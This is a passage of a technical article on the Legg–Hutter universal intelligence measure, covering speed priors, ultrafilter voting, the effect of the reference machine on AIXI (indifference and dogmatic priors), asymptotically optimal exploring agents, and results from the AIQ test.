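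The second is Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase *i*, a program *p* of length *l* runs for 2^(i−l) steps, provided that *l* is at most *i*. The prior is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the first sum covers all phases and the second covers the programs that output *x* in phase *i*. A program that needs *t* steps finishes in every phase from about *l* + log₂ *t* onwards. Adding up those phases gives it a weight of about 2 × 2^(−2l)/t, so each extra bit of length divides the weight by four.

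The table applies all three weightings to the earlier example with three environments, where the generalist's values were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and the specialist's were 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The calculations assume that the programs need 64, 32 and 1 steps, and they leave out any other programs for the same environments.

| | Steps | 2^(−K) | 2^(−Kt) | Speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 2-bit environment | 64 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1/512 |
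| Weight of 3-bit environment | 32 | 1/8 | 1/256 | 1/1,024 |
| Weight of 5-bit environment | 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/512 |
| Generalist's score | | 0.281 | 0.0117 | 0.0025 |
| Specialist's score | | 0.069 | 0.0320 | 0.0022 |

The specialist wins under Kt because its best environment is also the fastest. Under the speed prior, the extra penalty for length just restores the generalist's lead. Scores can be compared only within a column, because the weights have different totals in each column.

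An interactive environment that continues forever has no finite running time, so someone has to choose a period over which to measure it, such as the first thousand cycles. The reference machine also matters more than before. If one machine takes ten times as long as another to run every program, Kt rises by about 3.3 bits for every environment, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But if its running time is the square of the other's, the time penalty doubles, and slow environments lose far more weight than fast ones. Legg and Hutter note that Kt is independent of the machine, up to a constant, only if universal machines can simulate each other in linear time.

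A penalty for slow programs also reduces the weight of some environments that matter in practice. A chemical reaction might take a second in a laboratory but 2⁵⁰ steps to simulate on a computer. Those steps would divide its weight under Kt by about 10¹⁵, even though the agent wouldn't have to wait for a simulation. Chess keeps most of its weight because checking moves is quick, however long it takes to find good ones. The penalty applies only to the environment's computation, so an agent can use unlimited time without lowering its score.

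### How much weight very complex environments keep

In his paper on ultrafilters, Alexander objects that Υ is biased towards simple environments. He says that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's performance in those of at most 100 bits almost completely determines its score. The first part is certainly true, because only finitely many environments have programs of at most 100 bits. Hibbard makes the similar but safer claim that, for any reference machine and any margin of error, some finite set of environments determines the score to within that margin. Alexander's claim that environments of at most 100 bits are enough still needs testing.

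Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight but allows more environments. Chaitin (1975), in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, shows that fewer than 2ⁿ objects have a complexity below *n*. If the number were always close to 2ⁿ, the environments at each level of complexity would have roughly the same combined weight, and the total would be infinite. A more exact theorem gives the number of objects with complexity at most *n* as 2^(n−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of *n* itself.

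The reason is that programs on a prefix machine have to indicate where they end. A program can use about K(n) bits to specify its own length, which leaves about n − K(n) bits free. Each choice of the free bits can produce a different environment, for example one that sends those bits to the agent as observations. An environment with a complexity close to *n* has a weight of about 2^(−n), so all of them together have a weight of about

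2^(n−K(n)) × 2^(−n) = 2^(−K(n))

This combined weight is far more than the weight of any one environment. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a lower bound for 2^(−K(*n*)) of a constant times 1/(*n* × log² *n*). For *n* = 1,000, the bound is about 10⁻⁵ times the constant, while a single 1,000-bit environment has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The combined weight can be much larger when *n* is a simple number, such as 2 to the power of 2²⁰, because K(*n*) is then small. For some other numbers the bound is nearly exact, since *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) includes the result that K(*n*) exceeds log *n* + log log *n* + log log log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

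The lower bound, summed over all complexities above a cut-off of N bits, is proportional to 1/log N. Raising the cut-off from 100 to a million bits therefore reduces this bound on the remaining weight only by a factor of three. Reducing it by a factor of ten would require a cut-off of 10²⁰ bits.

The true remaining weight shrinks even more slowly. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) states that if a program can compute the terms of a series with a finite total, the remainder of that series is at most a constant times the remainder here. Andreev shows that the cut-off needed to bring the remainder below 2^(−n) grows faster than any function a program can compute. A sufficient cut-off exists for every margin of error, as Hibbard says, but no program can find one for every margin.

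These results don't refute the claim about 100 bits, because the constants are unknown and depend on the reference machine. The claim can be true on one machine and false on another, even if both rank all agents identically. Suppose a new machine requires 100 extra zeros at the start of every program. This divides every score by 2¹⁰⁰ and leaves the ranking the same, but no environment then has a complexity of 100 bits or less.

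Alexander may still be roughly right about what determines the ranking. For example, there are 2^1,000 environments that each contain a different 1,000-bit code and reward the agent for guessing its bits. If these environments had equal weights, an agent's average over them would be the same as its value in one environment that chooses the code by flipping coins, and the program for that environment is short. The real weights are roughly equal because nearly all the codes are close to incompressible, so an agent's performance in that one simple environment is a good indicator of what the whole group contributes to its score. At least for groups like this, complex environments can have a large combined weight without adding much information about which agent is better.

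### Letting environments vote

Alexander's voting method, mentioned earlier, avoids weights because each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward there, or for a tie. He defends ignoring the size of the difference by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all rewards are multiplied by 10,000. He considers only deterministic agents and environments.

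Counting votes doesn't work when infinitely many environments support each side, so Alexander uses an ultrafilter. This is a collection of sets of environments, which can be thought of as the groups that win elections. It must satisfy four conditions:

- The empty set is not a winning group.
- Adding environments to a winning group leaves it a winning group.
- The environments that belong to both of two winning groups also form a winning group.
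- For every set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning group.

If there are finitely many environments, these conditions make one environment a dictator, whose vote decides every election. In the three-environment example, the specialist wins if the dictator is the 5-bit environment, and the generalist wins otherwise. Alexander shows that a dictator makes a poor test of intelligence, because for any agent, there is another that earns the same reward in the dictator's environment by ignoring all observations and repeating the first agent's actions from memory. With infinitely many environments, there are also ultrafilters without a dictator, called free ultrafilters.

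Every ultrafilter gives exactly one result for each pair of agents: the first wins, the second wins or they tie. The comparisons also contain no cycles, because if A beats B in one winning group of environments and B beats C in another, A beats C in every environment the groups share, and these shared environments also form a winning group.

A simple kind of team acts as its first member if the first observation is an even number and as its second member if it is odd. Alexander also proves that if A beats A′ and B beats B′, the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. Comparisons by average reward don't have this property. In the table below, environments with even and odd first observations each have half the weight.

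| Agent | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Alexander left open whether Υ has this property. It doesn't, because Υ is also a weighted average, and an agent can play well after even observations and slightly worse than its rival after odd ones, or the reverse.

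The result about teams is less impressive than it sounds. Under an ultrafilter, either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning group, and the rest can't affect the comparison. The team therefore always ties with one of its own members.

Another theorem concerns agents that stop trying once they have earned enough reward. Suppose that no single reward exceeds 1 and that skipping a turn earns nothing. If agent B ties with a version of itself that stops when its total reward reaches 10, then any agent that beats B would still beat B if it stopped when its own total reached 11.

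The method can't decide most real comparisons. If one agent does better in every even-numbered environment on the list and another does better in every odd-numbered one, some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others the second. Since nobody can specify a free ultrafilter explicitly, no calculation can settle which one to use. Alexander concedes that Υ is easier to compute with, even though no program can compute it exactly.

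Every free ultrafilter ranks one agent above another if it earns more reward in all but finitely many environments on the list, even if the exceptions include every environment with a complexity of 100 bits or less. No finite set of environments can affect this ranking, whereas under Υ a finite set determines almost the whole score.

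## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

Under Υ, a finite set of environments determines almost the whole score, and the reference machine determines which environments belong to that set. Hibbard showed that a machine can be designed so that one chosen environment dominates the score. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI behave absurdly, and that any computable policy comes close to the top score on some machine.

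### Why prediction tolerates a change of machine

Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by at most a constant, which limits the effect on prediction error. Suppose the new machine can run any program written for the old one after reading 10 extra bits. The complexity of the rule behind a sequence then rises by at most 10 bits, so Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error rises by at most 0.35 × 10, or 3.5, even if the sequence never ends. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every universal machine.

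The constants can still be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on one machine's universal mixture and tested on another's. If complexities on the two machines differ by at most *c* bits, the weights of any rule differ by a factor of at most 4 to the power of *c*. The guarantee has the same form, but the factor can be about a million when *c* = 10.

Agents have no comparable protection. A predictor with a strange prior sees the same data as one with a sensible prior, so the evidence gradually corrects it, but an agent's actions determine which data it sees. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the rewards its policy brings. It generally doesn't learn what other actions would have brought, so a false belief about an action it never takes can last forever.

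### A machine on which all policies tie

Leike and Hutter's simplest example is the indifference prior. It is for an AIXI that lives for *m* cycles and has two actions, 0 and 1. They modify an ordinary machine so that every program begins with *m* extra bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before the environment receives it.

With a lifetime of two cycles, the extra bits can be 00, 01, 10 or 11, all with equal weight. If the agent plays 0 and then 1, the environment receives 01, 00, 11 or 10. If the agent plays 1 twice, the environment receives 11, 10, 01 or 00, which are the same four sequences. The agent's actions therefore don't affect its expected reward, so every policy has the maximum score and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

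Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of *m* bits or fewer, and it stops working if AIXI's lifetime gets longer. They point out that such a machine also makes the prediction guarantee useless in the short run, because a bound of more than *m* errors allows all of the first *m* predictions to be wrong.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow one chosen policy, and it doesn't need a fixed lifetime. Leike and Hutter use Hutter's slightly larger class of environments and discount later rewards, so that a best policy always exists.

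Choose any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that copies the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Then combine the two:

ξ′ = 1/(1 + ε) × ν + ε/(1 + ε) × ξ

This is still a universal mixture, because ξ gives every environment some weight and ξ′ keeps a fixed fraction of it. AIXI's behaviour under ξ′ follows in four steps:

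1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule multiplies both shares by the same factor, so they never change.
2. Let V be the value, under ξ, of continuing to follow π. Since ν copies ξ, following π has the same value V under ξ′.
3. Deviating earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
4. As long as V is greater than ε, the action that π recommends is the only best action.

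If ε is 0.001, ν has a share of 1,000/1,001. Suppose AIXI expects a value of 0.2 from doing nothing. Even a plan that would bring perfect rewards in every ordinary environment is worth less than 0.001 under ξ′, so AIXI does nothing. As long as it does nothing, it gets no evidence against ν. It has reason to act only if the value it expects from doing nothing falls to about 0.001 or lower.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI stick to a chosen policy even when that policy is clearly bad. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, for example, AIXI can keep following a policy that gets every third bit right and earns 1/3 on average, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. With a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something.

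The same trick works on other Bayesian agents if their environments can react to actions and the designer can choose the weights freely. As an exception, Leike and Hutter mention that an agent's value converges to the best possible if its mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent, and its planning horizon grows without limit.

### Scores near the minimum and the maximum

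For any computable policy π and any margin of error, some dogmatic prior brings AIXI's value within that margin of π's value in every environment. Discounting makes rewards after some cycle *k* negligible, so AIXI only has to match π up to that cycle. Only finitely many histories are possible by then, and π has a positive expected reward after each of them, so the prior's threshold ε can be set below all of these values.

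AIXI therefore has the highest score only if its planning and the scoring use the same reference machine. The table shows what can happen when they use different ones.

| Machine AIXI plans with | Machine that determines the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The same | AIXI has the highest score |
| Dogmatic about a very bad policy | Ordinary | AIXI scores close to the minimum |
| Ordinary | Rigged against AIXI's first action | AIXI scores at most ε, and some agents at least 1 − ε |

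The second row follows because some computable policy scores close to the minimum, and an AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy does too. For the third row, Leike and Hutter use a heaven-or-hell environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. Giving this environment a weight of 1 − ε produces the scores in the table.

Under a dogmatic prior, the favoured policy also scores within any chosen margin of the maximum, even if that policy is to do nothing. The maximum may be low, because ν gives the policy only the reward that ξ would. But a simpler design produces a score close to 1 by assigning nearly all the weight to an environment that gives full reward for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy.

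Such a score may measure very little, as a numerical example shows. Suppose an environment where action α leads to heaven and action β leads to hell has a weight of 0.999, and the ordinary mixture has a weight of 0.001. An agent that starts with α scores more than 0.999, and one that starts with β scores less than 0.001. Only a policy that chooses its first action at random could score between these numbers, and Leike and Hutter don't consider such policies. An agent that starts with β but solves every later problem therefore scores far lower than one that repeats α forever.

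Weights of the form 2^(−K) allow almost the same result. The machine could give the heaven-or-hell environment a one-bit program and put 11 extra bits in front of every other program. That environment's weight would then be 1/2, and the combined weight of all the other environments at most 1/2,048.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds for every universal prior, so the result seemed not to depend on the choice of reference machine.

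Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, using the earlier argument about two agents that act differently after some history. For any policy and a rival that differs from it in this way, a "buddy environment" rewards only the first policy's action at that point, so the rival can't do at least as well in every environment. The buddy environment is computable even if neither policy is, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It needs so little memory that the result also holds for some much smaller classes of environments.

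For example, an agent that always presses the left button is Pareto optimal, because any agent that ever presses the right button would score lower in an environment that punishes that press forever.

Balanced Pareto optimality, a stricter version of Pareto optimality, weighs gains in some environments against losses in others. Leike shows that a policy has this property exactly when it has the maximum Legg–Hutter score, so the property depends on the reference machine just as the score does. Leike and Hutter conclude that no optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine. The remaining guarantee is relative to a prior. *From AGI to ASI* states it as the claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the given prior.

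### Requiring machines to imitate each other cheaply

One might reply that nobody would choose a rigged machine. We could make this precise by requiring that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can each imitate the other with a short program, called a compiler. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the lengths of these compilers. The table gives these limits without the terms that depend only on the ordinary machine.

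| Rigged machine | Bits it needs to imitate the ordinary machine | Bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime *m* | *m* | K(*m*) |
| Dogmatic prior | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | K(π) + K(ε) |

Limiting the size of the first kind of compiler rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because that prior needs a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles. The limit barely affects the dogmatic prior, which needs only 10 bits when ε is 0.001. Those 10 bits add at most 3.5 to the bound on Solomonoff's total squared error, but they can make an agent do nothing indefinitely.

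A limit on the second kind prevents designers from building a dogmatic prior for a complicated policy into the machine. It still allows dogmatic priors for simple policies, such as doing nothing, because both compilers can be short when the policy is simple and ε is a round number.

It also requires an agreed ordinary machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reviews attempts to find one. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose one without being arbitrary. He expected the complexity values from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would be good enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*.

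Levin was more demanding, observing in 1977 that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only a difference of tens of bits is acceptable. He proposed a specific machine that he hoped would keep the difference that small. Chaitin based another on the programming language LISP, and John Tromp later designed one in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's machine. They roughly estimate that the constants between programming languages are around 10,000 to 100,000 bits, because an interpreter for a fairly complex language such as Pascal could once fit into several kilobytes.

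The weights in Υ have complexity in the exponent, so Levin's stricter standard applies. A difference of 300 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. The ranking of agents can change only if switching machines adds more bits to the complexity of some environments than to others, which the invariance theorem allows.

### The search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define a natural machine mathematically. He starts with a string of a million coin flips. On an ordinary machine, the string's probability is about 2 to the power of −1,000,000. A rigged machine can print the string when its input is 0 and, when the input begins with 1, run the rest as a program for the ordinary machine. The rigged machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least 1/2.

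The rigged machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one, because it has to be given the string. Müller suggests that unnatural machines are hard to imitate.

He turns this into a random walk among universal machines. Feeding a machine one bit makes it behave like another machine from then on, and the walk moves to that machine. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, a coin flip decides between them. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, regardless of where it began, these shares would measure how natural the machines are. Averaging over the machines, weighted by these shares, would give every string a probability that doesn't depend on a chosen machine.

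Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructs an endless chain of machines in which the *i*th reads *i* bits and leaves the chain only if they are all zeros. Otherwise it moves on to the next machine. The probability of staying in the chain forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

so the walk can drift away and never return.

Some smaller sets of machines do have fixed shares. For example, Müller considers machines that reset to one universal machine whenever a certain string appears in the input. But someone has to choose the string and the universal machine.

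Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Any computable way of renaming a machine's outputs, such as swapping 0s and 1s, turns a universal machine into another universal machine. If a method treats all renamings equally, infinitely many strings must have the same probability. Their total can't exceed 1, so each must have probability 0. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. His argument is strong against methods that use only the mathematical relations between machines, but people could still agree on a machine for practical reasons, as they agree on units of length.

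*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) averages over all universal machines and can use data to revise each machine's weight. Young proves that every such average equals the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine, and that every such prior equals some average. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to choosing starting weights over machines.

For prediction, data can largely correct these weights. Young shows that the total excess error on a dataset stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the dataset's size, so the average error per sequence approaches that of the true source. Data would help a dogmatic agent only if it included cases where someone deviated from the favoured policy, because the agent's own experience of following the policy fits ν and ξ equally well.

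### Symmetric machines

Leike and Hutter ask what properties a good reference machine should have. Alexander and Hutter propose their reward-punishment symmetry as one such property. Leike notes that in the original version of Υ, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, a similar symmetry gives the random agent a score of exactly 1/2.

In the simplest heaven-or-hell environment, action α leads to a total reward of 1 and β to −1. Under a symmetric reference machine, the dual environment has the same weight and reverses these rewards, so neither action is better on average.

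An environment can avoid this by first revealing which version it is. Suppose it begins with a reward of 0.01, then gives 0.99 for going right and −0.99 for going left. Its dual begins with −0.01 and gives the opposite rewards. The table shows the average if all the weight is on these two environments.

| Agent | Original | Dual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after 0.01, left after −0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
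| Left after 0.01, right after −0.01 | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Always left | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Always right | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Agents that ignore rewards therefore always score 0 on a symmetric machine, but rigging the machine can still push an agent that responds to rewards towards either end of the scale. Alexander and Hutter use an opening reward of 0.01 for another purpose, to show that on some symmetric machines no program can always determine whether an agent's score is positive.

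They also suggest using machines on which renaming an environment's actions doesn't change its complexity. Such a machine gives the same weight to an environment that rewards going left as to an otherwise identical one that rewards going right. It could still give nearly all the weight to an environment that rewards agents for repeating their first action, because renaming the actions doesn't change that rule.

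Alexander and Hutter suggest that the score's dependence on the reference machine could even be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. This is a consistent use of the formula, but a score then has no definite meaning until someone specifies the machine.

### Adding exploration

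The remaining reply is to change the agent instead of the reference machine. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. Later rewards count for less, so AIXI has to start collecting reward before it has learned much, and it keeps the biases of its prior.

Extra exploration can help, as in Thompson sampling, where the agent picks an environment at random and follows the best policy for it. With a dogmatic prior and ε = 0.001, it picks an environment other than ν about once in a thousand draws. If the best policy for that environment deviates from π, so does the agent, and it can rule out ν as soon as it then receives any reward.

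Two standards for such agents compare the agent's value with the best value still available from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between these values shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero. Suppose one button pays out with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. An agent that presses the worse button only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal but not strongly optimal. Neither standard uses weights, so neither depends on the reference machine.

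Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, review several agents that meet one of these standards:

- Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal.
- BayesExp is also weakly asymptotically optimal. It explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, which decreases over time.
- Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts later rewards geometrically or in a similar way. It is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

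Occasional random actions are not enough if they become rarer too quickly. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* in cycle *t* may miss features of an environment that appear only at ever longer intervals.

Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing a theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe that theorem as covering deterministic policies, including AIXI. No such policy can keep the eventual gap below 1/4 in every environment. Inq chooses at random whether to explore, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal when its horizon is bounded, but leaves open whether agents that look further and further ahead can achieve the same.

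Kim and Lee add an agent called AIQI, which doesn't model its environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and acts at random with a small fixed probability. They prove that for any positive number, AIQI can be set up so that its eventual gap is below that number. The proof requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. These depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

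This exploration can be dangerous. An agent in a trap still counts as optimal under both standards. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for strongly asymptotically optimal agents. If such an agent can't find a way to get nearly perfect rewards forever, any given event either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. For example, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. This is because it can never rule out better rewards from some untested course of action, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at a dangerous action has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

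Mentee, an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents, leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to act more often when it expects to learn more, and it asks less and less over time. In the long run it is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mentor, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how good the mentor is. In a test in a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

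Asymptotic optimality also can't replace Υ as a measure. An agent either has the property or lacks it, so the property can't rank two agents that both have it. And it doesn't depend on how an agent acts during any finite period, so an agent that acts at random for its first trillion cycles and then switches to Inq's method still qualifies.

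## Estimating the score of real systems

No program can calculate Υ exactly, but a finite test can estimate it for agents that run on real computers. Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It draws environments at random, with simpler ones more likely, so the tester never has to find an environment's Kolmogorov complexity.

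### How AIQ works

AIQ samples programs as in the coin-flip version of Solomonoff's prior, so a plain average over them already favours simple environments:

estimated score = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

Each V is the agent's reward in one trial on one sampled program. This weighting counts every program for an environment, whereas 2^(−K) counts only the shortest. Sampling saves a great deal of computing. The C-test, a 1998 test made of sequence-prediction problems, required calculating the complexity of each problem, which for a program of 15 symbols meant running more than two trillion programs.

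The reference machine runs BF, a minimal programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, add or subtract 1, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. The test then works as follows:

1. Draw random symbols until the symbol that ends a program comes up.
2. Delete pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus. Discard the program unless it can both read and write.
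3. Put the agent's latest and earlier actions on the input tape and run the program. Its first output symbol sets the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation.
4. Discard the program if any cycle takes more than 1,000 steps. About 90% of programs stay within this limit.
5. Continue for a fixed number of cycles, called an episode, without discounting later rewards.
6. Run the same program again with the sign of every reward reversed.
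7. Average the results over all the sampled programs.

One very short program reads the agent's action and outputs it as the reward. With five symbols, 0 to 4, spread evenly over the reward scale, playing 4 earns 100 per cycle and playing 0 earns −100. An agent that always plays 4 earns 100 per cycle in one run and −100 in the other, where the signs are reversed, so it averages 0. An agent that learns whether the signs are reversed can earn close to 100 in both runs. As on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines, an agent that ignores its rewards has an expected score of 0.

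AIQ drops Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward because nobody can tell in general whether a program will exceed it. Geometric discounting would also keep the total finite, but it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

Many agents are slow to run, so Legg and Veness tried to get the same precision from fewer trials. They grouped programs by length and by the symbol patterns they contain, sampled more heavily from groups with more varied results, and corrected for this in the average. This made the test about four times as efficient and cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%. Running each program with both signs helped less, typically by a factor below 1.5.

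When the aim is to compare two agents, both can face the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is then

variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × covariance

If two scores each have a variance of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.8, their difference has a variance of 0.1. With separate samples, the variance would be 0.5, and the tester would need five times as many programs for the same precision.

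### The scores and their reproduction

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-term reward it expects from each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
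- HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and planning with randomly simulated futures.

Each test used 10,000 samples, except those of MC-AIXI, which takes much longer to run. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, Random scored 0 and the other agents scored progressively higher in the order listed. Shorter episodes lowered the scores but didn't change the order, except that MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learns slowly.

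In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. The table shows how much higher or lower his best score for each agent was than the original, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
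| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The simpler agents scored close to their original results, and the ranking by best score stayed the same. But in the longest episodes, all five agents scored lower than they did originally, by more than the intervals can explain. The gap is largest for MC-AIXI, whose original settings are unknown.

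MC-AIXI has no single AIQ, because its score depends heavily on those settings. Vadinský tried 840 configurations, which averaged 47.5 in episodes of 100,000 cycles. Those that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, and the rest averaged 49.5. The best group in his analysis averaged 51.9 and the worst 26.8.

Legg and Veness found that a longer memory stopped raising MC-AIXI's score once its model covered a context of depth 8, and in Vadinský's best group a depth of 8 did better than 16 or 32. Legg and Veness suggest that a larger model might help only in longer episodes. More planning effort did consistently raise the score in their tests.

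Vadinský also corrected Legg and Veness's claim that results were robust to the number of symbols on the tape, which sets the number of available actions. They had reported qualitatively similar results with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols. In the reproduction, every agent except Freq scored lower with more actions. MC-AIXI's score fell most, and the order of the agents changed. Vadinský suspects that the agents' settings were too finely tuned to the five-symbol version. Longer observations made no significant difference, as in the original study.

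In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judges the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and perhaps not complex enough to reveal large differences between agents. Later results are consistent with this assessment. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) compared Q-learning with VPG and PPO, two methods that train neural networks. Given enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores, and large differences appeared only when training was short.

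### What more samples cannot fix

The intervals around an AIQ score cover sampling error, which comes from the chance of drawing easy or hard programs. This error falls with the square root of the number of programs. Since the average reward in a trial lies between −100 and 100, a plain average over independent programs has a 95% interval of at most about 2 points either way with 10,000 programs, and at most about 1 point with 40,000.

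As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the agent's average reward over BF programs that pass the filters, in episodes of the chosen length. This average differs from Υ, and sampling more programs doesn't reduce the difference.

The time limit is one source of the difference. Suppose an agent averages 50 on the 90% of programs that stay within 1,000 steps. If the other 10% also defined proper environments, its average over all of them could be anywhere from 35 to 55. This range is a worst case, since many of these programs never finish. Legg and Veness raised the limit and saw no measurable effect, so the actual error is probably much smaller, at least for slightly slower programs.

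Episode length matters more. MC-AIXI scores highest after 100,000 cycles but not in short episodes, so the ranking depends on the length chosen. Υ avoids this choice only because it is defined over an interaction that never ends.

The choice of reference machine is the hardest part of the estimate to assess. Legg and Veness expect a machine resembling the language Lisp to favour agents that handle lists well, and one resembling Prolog to favour logical rules. They accept that their machine is a single data point, but are encouraged that it was the first and only one they tried. Varying it, for example by swapping the order of reward and observation on the tape, left the results much the same. But these variations were all small changes to BF, so they are little evidence of how results would differ on a machine built on different principles.

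Some programs also provide no information about an agent. Vadinský lists several kinds, including those that set rewards purely by chance and those that replace the agent's action with a random symbol. If a fifth of the sample set rewards purely by chance, with positive and negative rewards equally likely, no agent could expect to score more than 80, so a score of 50 would be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

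### People against a simple learner

AIQ tests every agent on the same mix of programs, many of which will be far too easy or too hard for it. The anytime test of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapts to the agent, moving to more complex environments after good results and simpler ones after bad results. They intend it for any biological or artificial system, at any level of ability and any speed. The tester can stop at any moment and still get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate with more time. Unlike in Υ, the weights given to environments depend on the agent being tested.

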